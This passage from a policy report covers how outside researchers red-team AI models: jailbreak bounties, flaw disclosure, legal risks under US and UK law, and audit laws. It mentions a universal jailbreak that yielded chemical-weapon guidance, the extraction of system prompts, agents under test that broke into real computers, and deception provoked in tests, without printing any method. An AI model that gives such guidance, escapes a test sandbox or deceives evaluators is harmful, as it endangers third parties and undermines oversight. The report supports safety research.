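| OpenAI | Bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Researchers must win acceptance and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | A similar bounty programme, plus an open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | The open channel is unpaid and covers little else |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a form for illegal content | No place to describe the method, and no promise of action |
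| Meta | Its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks | No specific route |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No assurance of a reply |

The SpaceXAI entry is based partly on what happened when Barton-Cooper emailed the company in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Google's exclusion in the table is only partial. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Google's vulnerability programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that the company defines, and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere.

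Barton-Cooper has reported a jailbreak and Gleave leads a group that tests models, so both would benefit from better channels. But they also praise part of what Anthropic does, which makes their account of the company hard to attribute to self-interest. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The biological programme forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly forced the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak. If they are right, Anthropic could run its other programmes more openly too.

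### HackerOne's standard promise

In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs vulnerability programmes for other organizations, announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It implements the legal half of the 2024 proposal as an option that clients can turn on in their settings. A company that adopts it recognizes good-faith AI research as authorized, refrains from legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The research can include probing a model's behaviour and bypassing its safety measures, which older safe harbours seldom covered.

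The framework follows the 2024 proposal closely on good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, its guide for clients, advises that a company shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common research practice, and the company can't withdraw protection retroactively. The guide doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute if they still disagree.

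The more serious gap is that adopting the safe harbour doesn't change which systems or problems a programme covers, so a company could display the badge while its programme still excluded jailbreaks. The protection also covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests Claude inside another company's app may need promises from both companies. HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention account suspensions. The limited exemptions might help with those, but a researcher would want that in writing.

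HackerOne applies its older safe harbour for traditional security research by default, but clients have to opt in to the AI version. The announcement listed Anthropic as a customer but didn't name any company that had opted in. OpenAI runs its bounty programme through a competitor, Bugcrowd, and Google runs its own, so the framework doesn't automatically cover either of them. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still thought that safe harbours might not clearly cover jailbreak research. HackerOne's AI safe harbour is useful, but there is little sign so far that the largest developers have adopted it.

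### Who gets permission?

Developers prefer to choose which researchers to trust with access. OpenAI had a researcher access programme in 2024 that subsidized use of its models, and Anthropic gave a limited number of researchers early access. These programmes can solve the cost problem, but Longpre and colleagues complained that applicants sometimes heard nothing back, and that researchers who knew OpenAI employees seemed to have an easier time.

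Anthropic now also offers vetted access to models with adjusted safeguards. Its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program are for people whose legitimate work would otherwise trigger those safeguards, such as a security specialist testing a client's network for vulnerabilities. Each program has its own eligibility criteria.

Vetted access is valuable for measuring what a model can do, but it doesn't suit the Zulu experiment. The researcher wants to know how the safeguards work for an ordinary customer, so loosening them would spoil the test. She would still need separate authorization to jailbreak the standard version. She might also have trouble showing that she needs access, because neither programme is for studying languages.

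The bounty programmes invite people to attack the normal safeguards, but the company sets the target. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some run for only a month or two and concern a particular product or kind of attack, and they want year-round programmes that cover more kinds of harm. A biological weapons bounty, for example, won't pay a researcher for discovering that Zulu speakers get worse advice about self-harm, even though that finding is important.

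Selecting applicants can therefore narrow the questions researchers study, even if nobody intends it to. Applicants have an incentive to propose projects they expect the company to like, and those who refuse a confidentiality agreement drop out. Longpre and colleagues also heard of researchers choosing milder attacks because they feared the consequences of stronger ones. These reports come from informal conversations with people who did the work anyway, so they can't establish how common the problem is. They probably understate it, because the people most deterred weren't part of those conversations.

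Even researchers with good connections to companies have limited influence over them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper report that companies listen to such groups but dispute how serious a flaw is and decide on their own when to fix it.

### One flaw, several companies

Suppose the researcher gets permission and finds that the Zulu requests work. She has to decide whom to tell, because a weakness in one model often exists in others. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) sets out a plan on behalf of 34 authors. Researchers would follow a checklist and write up each flaw in a standard report. Developers would protect good-faith researchers and offer bounties for flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected and, after a delay, to the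 public.

The report identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. It also names the policy that the model's behaviour violates and includes tags to help the recipient set priorities. For harmful outputs, the researcher should state how often they occur, because a single one might be a fluke. For example, reporting that the model answered 140 of 2,000 dangerous requests in Zulu and 6 of 2,000 in English gives the developer a result to reproduce and a way to check whether a fix has worked.

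Existing forms don't make it easy to report flaws. The *FLARE-AI* survey found that the forms in 12 reporting systems ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and that only three systems accepted anonymous reports. It also found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, even when the same flaw might affect the competitors' systems.

FLARE-AI is free software meant to replace the separate forms. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last one ends the normal process and directs the user to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Other users must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. They can then download the report or send it to developers, security agencies and incident databases in one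 step.

If the Zulu flaw affects models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as an open-weight model, and the researcher reports it through OpenAI's biological bounty, the confidentiality agreement may prevent her from telling Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's bounty raises the same problem, and Google's feedback button has no room to describe her method. With FLARE-AI, she could tag all the models and prepare one report. But when the software came out in July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports.

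To tag all four models as having the flaw, she must first test them all, which could mean breaking three companies' terms even though the results would help those companies. A coordination centre could instead pass her first report to the other developers and ask them to run the prompts themselves. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organizations subscribe to tags, including tags for a type of harm. Developers could use these to learn of flaws that outsiders have so far confirmed only in a competitor's model.

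Choosing a publication date is harder. If OpenAI fixes the flaw in a week and Google takes five months, publishing the prompts after the first fix exposes Google's users. Waiting for the last fix lets the slowest company delay publication for everyone. The open-weight model makes the choice harder still, because nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded.

A coordination centre would set the period and judge requests to extend it, which is better than leaving the decision to any one company. It could also let researchers publish a finding without the details needed to repeat the attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to protect full prompts and harmful outputs, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. In the Zulu case, the public could learn after 90 days that safeguards were weaker in some languages,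 and by how much, without seeing the 200 requests. But a centre that held reports of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for thieves. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by not storing reports centrally.

### What if the researcher is an attacker?

Developers have good reason to be careful, because a terrorist and a researcher looking for the same jailbreak send similar messages. If a company never suspended self-described researchers, many more users would soon claim to be researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

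After-the-fact review works well for the legal promise. An attacker who steals data or helps build a weapon hasn't acted in good faith, so the promise doesn't protect him. The company gives up only the right to sue people who followed the rules. It is difficult to see how that makes an attack easier, and the terms of service probably don't deter attackers.

Review after the fact works less well for accounts. If a model explains how to make a pathogen more transmissible, closing the account a week later doesn't take away what the attacker learned. Logging helps the company find out what happened, trace the account and fix the flaw, but it has the same weakness.

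A company can keep a researcher's account open without turning off its filters, so the model can still refuse requests. Someone posing as a researcher would mainly gain more attempts before a ban, which matters because people find jailbreaks by trying repeatedly. The company could limit this advantage by capping the number of attempts and pausing the account when requests depart from the registered plan.

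Vetting is the strongest protection for the most dangerous subjects, but companies don't have to do all of it. The 2024 proposal would let universities and non-profits authorize researchers, and would hold each institution responsible for misuse of its API keys. A university knows its staff better than OpenAI does and has less reason to avoid findings that embarrass the company. But it may be wary of being associated with risky work, and unaffiliated researchers would need another organization to sponsor them.

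How closely researchers should be checked depends on the potential harm. Testing whether a model gives biased hiring advice or reveals private data should require little more than registration and a promise to follow the rules, with review if something goes wrong. Researchers seeking working instructions for a biological weapon should expect an identity check, close monitoring and limits on what they may publish. The Zulu researcher could often avoid such dangerous requests by using ones that the model ought to refuse but whose answers are already easy to find. If the safeguards fail on those, the developer can test the dangerous ones itself.

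## When can testing an AI system expose a researcher to legal liability?

The researcher with the Zulu prompts could lose her account for breaking a developer's terms. She could also face a lawsuit or a criminal charge, depending on what she does. Typing prompts into a chatbot seems to carry little legal risk in the United States, though no statute clearly protects it. Testing whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material can be a crime. If an AI agent under test breaks into a stranger's computer, it is unclear who would have to pay for the damage.

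### Unauthorized access after *Van Buren*

The main American anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). It forbids obtaining information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or exceeding one's authorized access. Prosecutors can bring charges, and victims can sue if their losses reach a threshold, usually $5,000 in a year. Courts long disagreed about whether someone could violate the Act just by using a computer for a forbidden purpose.

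The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, and not by misusing the parts they may enter.

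On that reading, a researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot through her own account probably doesn't violate the Act, because the developer gave her access to the interface she used. Her defense would be much weaker if her prompts opened another customer's files.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a contract alone can put a computer system off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier. The question matters to a researcher who opens a new account after a ban, because her new password works even though the company has told her to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook's computers after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Ignoring a direct order to stop is therefore riskier than breaking a general rule in the terms of service.

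The Department of Justice (2022) has also instructed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. Its definition of such research, which the 2024 safe harbour proposal adapted, covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". A test of whether a model gives women worse career advice doesn't fit that description. A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions comes closer, since it defeats a protective measure, but it doesn't involve breaking into a system. HackerOne (2024) asked the department to extend the policy to red teaming for "non-security harms", which suggests that the existing wording left doubt about whether such testing was covered.

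A bias researcher may not need the extension, because the same policy advises prosecutors that breaking terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge. It mentions fictional accounts on hiring websites as an example, and investigators often use such accounts to test for discrimination.

Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the Act. If the specialists advise against it, the prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General, according to Legal News (2022). But the department can change its policy. EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) also points out that the policy doesn't stop private lawsuits or charges under state hacking laws, some of which are broader than the Act.

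Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) included the Act among the risks they described to Congress in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They did not name any AI researcher whom a company had sued or a prosecutor had charged under it.

### Is a jailbreak a digital break-in?

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, and security researchers already have one.

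In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. Academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, which advocates legal protection for good-faith hacking, wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" research more broadly, including tests for discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful outputs. Klyman and colleagues report that the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported an exemption.

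Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* reports that the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Library of Congress agreed. She considered the research valuable and likely to be lawful under copyright law. But she concluded in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) that the companies' control of their own closed platforms held the research back, and that section 1201 probably didn't apply to it anyway.

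She reasoned that a password controls access, but a researcher who opens a new account after a ban enters a valid password. Most district courts that have considered the question say that using valid credentials isn't circumvention, even without permission. Rate limits require a user to wait, not to supply a key, and a researcher who slows down a script is complying with them. Safety filters and training don't work like a lock either, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through. The system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other, even though the prompt may defeat the developer's intention.

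The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, agreed with most of this but considered jailbreaks that make a model reveal its system prompt to be circumvention. This objection has some force because a system prompt is a particular text that the developer has hidden, so extracting it looks more like gaining access to a work than getting a model to write an offensive poem does.

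The researchers' own evidence also suggested that the main obstacle was the companies' control over accounts, which an exemption from copyright law would not have changed. One team had left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main jailbreaking study because repeated attempts led to account suspension. The artist whom Midjourney banned had opened two more accounts and finished his project. Midjourney added a warning about "legal action" to its terms, but there was no evidence that it threatened him with a claim under section 1201.

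The Center for Cybersecurity Policy treated the ruling as a partial win because a researcher threatened under section 1201 for jailbreaking can now cite the Register's reasoning in her defense. Harley Geiger, one of the center's two writers, had argued for the exemption at the hearings on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council, so he had a reason to interpret the refusal favorably. But his reading is fair, and he acknowledges that researchers still have no exemption and that anyone who breaks encryption for a purpose other than security research may still be liable.

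The win is also tentative, because Perlmutter repeatedly limited her conclusions to a record she called thin, and a court with better evidence could disagree. But she warned that granting an unnecessary exemption might imply that research outside its terms was illegal.

The next round of Section 1201 exemptions has begun. Petitions were due by 24 August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On 28 October, the office published a proposed rule that grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Exemptions from this round would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The office plans to renew nearly all existing exemptions, but AI researchers have none to renew and would need a new one. The office's announcement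 doesn't make clear whether any of the ten classes covers their work.

### Breach of contract

A researcher can break a contract without violating any hacking law. At the 2024 hearings, a representative of copyright owners who opposed the exemption correctly argued that the Copyright Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability". A researcher's best defence is the developer's written permission or a voluntary safe harbour that waives the relevant terms.

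Without either, she could argue that the developer lost nothing. A company that sues for breach of contract normally has to show what the breach cost it, and a few thousand prompts from a paying customer cost very little. The developer might claim that her published findings drove customers away. X, the social media company, made a similar argument in 2023 against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had collected posts to study hate speech. X claimed to have lost tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal trial judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. By then, the non-profit had spent about eight months defending itself.

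The researchers who gave evidence to the Copyright Office described bans and said they feared lawsuits, but they named no developer that had sued one of them for breach of contract. Evaluators with confidentiality agreements probably face a greater risk than ordinary customers, because a developer can more easily show a loss when someone reveals a trade secret.

### When a successful test creates an illegal image

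If a child protection charity tests whether an image generator will refuse to depict child abuse and the safeguard fails, the tester has created an abuse image. The UK government's factsheet on the new law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), confirms that creating or possessing such an image is already illegal in the UK, even if AI generated it. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) adds that a tester could commit an offence by creating one inadvertently. The foundation has a practical interest in testing these tools because it finds and removes abuse images online.

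The government's answer is an authorised-tester scheme, which works roughly as follows:

1. Ministers make regulations that create a defence to specified offences. Both Houses of Parliament must approve them.
2. The Secretary of State authorises particular people or organizations and can attach conditions, such as how they must handle the images.
3. An authorised tester who creates prohibited material during permitted testing can use the defence.
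4. The Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulations may also charge testers fees and make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that ministers wanted to set the technical conditions in regulations because AI changes quickly. The scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote to another peer that the scheme would also let testers check whether AI systems help with child abuse in other ways, such as by giving advice on grooming.

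The law received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force in June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Ministers don't appear to have made the testing regulations yet, and nobody can rely on the new defence until they do.

The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) will also make it an offence to possess an AI model made or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the Act's official text, this offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The Act includes a defence for people who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A researcher who downloads such a model to study how criminals altered it might qualify, but she would have to prove her purpose after being charged, so prior authorisation would be much safer.

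American federal law also bans computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real child abuse. A person charged with possession has a narrow defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That defence would be of little use to a team that needs hundreds of attempts to measure how often a safeguard fails. The law contains no general exception for testing AI models, and the British scheme has no obvious American counterpart.

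Evaluators can avoid some of the legal risk by testing indirectly. They can check whether a filter blocks a request before the model creates anything, or test separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can produce legal adult pornography. But these methods don't show whether the complete system would produce an abuse image, which is what a developer most needs to know.

### If an agent attacks a stranger's computer

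A researcher who tests an AI agent can harm people who never agreed to take part, as happened in the summer of 2026. Courts don't appear to have decided who is liable for such harm.

A criminal charge would be hard to prove. The agent can't be a defendant, because the law doesn't treat software as a person. The CFAA punishes intentional access, and an evaluator who thought the test environment was sealed did not intend the agent to reach anyone outside it. A prosecutor might reply that the evaluator told the agent to break into its target and was mistaken only about who owned it. Irregular's exercise, in which a fictional target had the same name as a real website, would raise this question. The evaluator could answer that the CFAA requires intending to get in without permission, not just intending to get in. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is more explicit, since its basic offence requires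 the person to know that the access is unauthorized.

The owner of the damaged computer would have a better chance of winning a negligence claim, which doesn't require intent. The owner would have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused the damage. Anthropic's new conditions for cyber tests could become evidence of which precautions are reasonable. After that summer's incidents, an evaluator who fails to check a sealed environment or monitor a run will have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

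The evaluator's best defence might be that the loss was purely financial. American courts often reject negligence claims for such losses, which might include the cost of investigating a break-in and changing passwords. Deleted data is harder to classify. An owner could also sue under the CFAA, but would have the same difficulty proving intent as a prosecutor.

The evaluator and the developer would probably blame each other, since the evaluator may have left an internet connection open and the developer may have supplied a model with its safeguards switched off. Their contract can determine which of them finally pays, but it can't stop the owner of the affected system from suing either one. A developer's safe harbour can't stop such a suit either, because a company can waive only its own claims. Small evaluators should therefore agree on who covers such losses, and check their insurance, before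 they give an agent hacking tools.

### Documented harm and reported fear

Researchers have documented closed accounts, lost subscription fees and at least one experiment that was scaled back. The evidence that the law has stopped research is much weaker. When supporters of the copyright exemption spoke of "chilling effects", Perlmutter looked for a project abandoned because of section 1201 and found none. She also noted several studies that had jailbroken ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Bard without apparent trouble.

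The closest thing to a legal accusation in that record is OpenAI's allegation that the New York Times's tests of its models amounted to hacking. OpenAI made the allegation when it asked a court to dismiss part of the newspaper's copyright infringement suit. Although OpenAI was defending itself against a well-funded opponent, not suing a researcher, an academic could still reasonably find the allegation worrying.

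Fear of liability is also hard to document, because a student whose supervisor advises against a project doesn't usually publish a paper about it. Klyman and colleagues argue that much of the existing research comes from groups with direct connections to the companies, and that less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration accepted researchers' statements about this fear as evidence, while Perlmutter wanted specific examples. Both positions are defensible, but only a survey that included people who had dropped projects could show how common the problem is.

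Abuse imagery is the clearest case of the law obstructing tests. In the House of Lords' *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government acknowledged that developers and safety organizations faced "significant legal jeopardy". Its memorandum also stated that developers couldn't tell when their safeguards failed. The test itself can produce an illegal image, so there is no need to speculate about researchers' state of mind.

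### Should researchers have immunity?

Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to add AI to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that included a safe harbour for research on social media. They reported that several companies had said they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them. Their proposal and the others would help with different problems:

| Protection | Stage | What it would stop | What would remain |
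|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from section 1201 | Refused in 2024; new round under way | Copyright claims over bypassing access controls | Hacking and contract claims, account bans |
| Wider Justice Department policy | HackerOne requested it in 2024 | Most federal hacking charges for good-faith tests | Private lawsuits, state charges, account bans |
| Safe harbour in the platform bill | Klyman and colleagues proposed it in 2024 | Legal claims over good-faith research on AI platforms, depending on the wording | Account bans, unless Congress also restricted them |
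| UK testing defence | Enacted, but apparently awaiting regulations | Charges for specified image offences | Risk for anyone without authorisation |

Of these, only the department's policy would leave the law unchanged. Officials could widen the policy fastest because it needs no vote in Congress, but a later administration could also withdraw it.

The main objection to broad immunity is that criminals would claim it. The Justice Department already warns that someone who finds a flaw in order to extort money from the owner isn't acting in good faith, even if they call it research. Perlmutter was reluctant to authorize research on other people's servers without their permission because each answer from a large model costs the company money. Heavy use by people who had bypassed its limits might make it harder to offer a free service.

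Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", since foreign adversaries will look for the same flaws anyway. They add that only researchers who follow strict rules would get protection. The second point is stronger, because an adversary may never find a particular jailbreak, and a careless researcher can leak it. Tests can also be risky in themselves, as the agents that attacked real computers in 2026 were taking part in tests.

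Strict rules reduce the danger but don't remove it, because a court can usually apply them only after the test. The British scheme avoids this by checking testers in advance. Advance checks suit tests involving abuse imagery, which is illegal to possess and which few organizations need to create. They would suit bias research poorly, because a government that chose the testers could exclude its critics, and academics might wait months for permission to run simple tests, such as asking a chatbot about job applications.

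Congress could protect most prompt-based research from civil and criminal claims if researchers used their own accounts, avoided other people's data, kept their request volume reasonable and reported serious flaws privately first. Courts, not developers, would decide whether someone had met those conditions. The protection shouldn't cover damage to third parties. If a researcher's agent wipes a hospital's records, the hospital still needs someone to pay for the repairs, even if the researcher acted in good faith.

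## How do audit laws and developer liability affect independent research?

Protecting researchers from lawsuits doesn't give developers a reason to commission tests or act on the results, but other laws can. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors. If a developer is sued, a court can count a good test as evidence that the developer took care. Governments can also refuse to buy AI from companies that haven't been audited, and Brundage and colleagues want especially strong purchasing rules for health and defence.

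Audit laws and developer liability create demand for outside evidence, though not always for research. A law that requires auditors to check whether a company followed its own procedures may produce more work for accountants than for people who test models.

### Europe's rule and its two exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", but lets them do the work themselves. The Code of Practice goes further. Developers who sign it promise that qualified outsiders will also evaluate a new model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions:

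- The developer can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment.
- The developer can't find qualified evaluators, despite starting early and, for example, holding a public call for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are sensible, but developers could stretch them. The first depends on a comparison with an older model, which gave little assurance in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol. The second could apply often, since qualified groups are scarce in some subjects. Those groups may also all decline if a company offers a week of access and a strict confidentiality agreement.

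The Code also covers testing after release. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. Signatories may not sue these evaluators or close their accounts over their findings if the evaluators act responsibly, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. This is close to the safe harbour researchers asked for in 2024. But it protects evaluators the company has accepted, so it may not help the researcher with the Zulu prompts.

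Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) explain in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper, that it can demand information, require safeguards, take a model off the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. A scientific panel can alert it to a risky model, so a published finding could lead to an official evaluation. Paskov and colleagues want developers' tests to be easy for other institutions to run, which would help the Commission's experts repeat them.

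The Code is voluntary. The Commission can't fine a signatory just for skipping an outside evaluation, but the developer would then have to show in some other way that it had met the Act's requirements. Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, has to do the same.

### Illinois, California and New York

No American state had an audit requirement for advanced AI in force in 2026. Of the three states with laws on the largest developers, only Illinois will require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislators had also proposed audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law omits them.

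On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom approved two California laws that regulate auditors. Under *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), the state will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but developers do not have to hire one. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

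| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who does it | A competent third party that the developer hires | Organizations the state designates, if a company wants one | Registered auditors | No audit |
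| Standard | The Act's requirements, including the developer's own safety framework | Methods that each organization proposes and the state considers | Widely recognized industry standards, where suitable ones exist | No audit standard |
| Start | 1 January 2028 | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2027 for the law's other duties |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted audit report | The state's criteria | Auditors' details and procedures, not their reports | Developers' safety plans and transparency reports |

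Most researchers fall outside all four laws. New York exempts academic research, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that a company doesn't become a frontier developer by using or building on someone else's model. An academic who publishes a jailbreak wouldn't have to register in California, because she isn't auditing anyone's compliance. METR might have to register if a developer hired it to check its compliance with the safety framework that California law requires.

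### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a developer pay its auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report covers material departures from the law, the company's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and describe what kind of information it removed and why. State officials also receive the redacted version.

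The developer largely chooses what the auditor checks it against. It has to write a safety framework covering ten subjects, such as how it identifies dangerous capabilities and uses third parties to assess risks, and then follow it. But the Act sets no danger threshold and no minimum amount of outside testing, so a company that promised one week of black-box testing and delivered it could pass, while one that promised two months of deeper testing and managed only six weeks could fail.

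This arrangement gives voluntary standards a way to become binding. A framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If the developer commits to reporting its tests according to STREAM, the auditor can check whether it did. The developer can later drop the commitment if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

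Some of the definitions help evaluators. Sharing a model mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can give outsiders an unreleased version without first publishing a transparency report. Deception that a test was designed to provoke doesn't count as a reportable incident either. Without that exception, companies might avoid tests like Apollo's.

Employees who want to talk to an outside evaluator may get less legal protection. The engrossed version of the Illinois bill protected employees who reported serious dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who reported them to an evaluator such as METR.

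The penalties are small for companies of this size. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold. Bad publicity may matter more, since the developer has to publish the auditor's conclusions. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit before 2028, so some demand for auditors could arrive early.

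The White House Accord of September 2026 is weaker still, because no regulator can fine a company for breaking its voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Congress could create a stronger system. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers. Illinois can let developers follow a federal law instead of its own if the federal requirements for audits and incident reports are at least as strict.

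### A test that might find a defect

Even without an audit law, a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for defects. How strong that reason is depends on what injured people can prove.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new agent has a serious defect. If it does, there is a 5% chance that the defect will cause $1 billion of damage. An outside evaluator offers a $2 million test that would find the defect 80% of the time, and repairing it would cost $3 million. Without the test, the expected damage is

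$$0.10 \times 0.05 \times \$1{,}000\text{ million} = \$5\text{ million}$$

With the test, only a missed defect could cause damage, and the expected damage falls to $1 million. The test and the occasional repair cost $2.24 million on average, so society as a whole is better off with the test. The developer, however, compares only the costs it expects to bear itself:

| What the developer has to pay for | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test |
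|---|---|---|
| All the damage | $5.0 million | $3.24 million |
| One case in five, because victims struggle to prove carelessness | $1.0 million | $2.44 million |
| One case in five if it ran the test, nine in ten if it didn't | $4.5 million | $2.44 million |

The developer buys the test in the first and third cases, but not in the second. Even if skipping the test always brought a $1 million fine, skipping it in the second case would cost only $2 million in total, so the developer still wouldn't buy it.

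Independent research can help move a developer from the second case to the third. If outside evaluators have shown that a test works and most competitors run it, a court can more easily conclude that a careful company would have run it too.

Now suppose the repair would delay the launch and cost $30 million. A developer that doesn't know about the defect would pay an average of $10 million in the second case. Once a report describes the defect, victims might win nine times out of ten, and launching without the repair would cost the developer an average of $45 million. The developer would make the repair, which is the right result, but it would have been $20 million better off, on average, if it had never found the defect.

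### Reports that nobody wants to write

American plaintiffs can usually demand relevant documents from the company they are suing, including evaluators' reports. A company may try to prevent this by having its lawyers commission the work, so it can claim the report is confidential legal advice. Cybersecurity already has this problem. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that after a data breach, lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing full reports or recommending improvements, which made it harder to learn from the breach.

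An AI evaluator could face similar pressure to report bad news by phone rather than in writing. A spoken warning might still lead to a fix, but other researchers couldn't check it or use it to improve a standard. The Illinois law could add to the pressure. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company with an alarming report in its files would have more trouble using that exception than one that had never investigated the risk.

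European law removes some of the legal advantage developers gain from not knowing about defects in their products. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that goes on the market from December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Manufacturers can generally defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence doesn't depend on what the company itself knew, so a published jailbreak could weaken it even if nobody at the company had read the paper.

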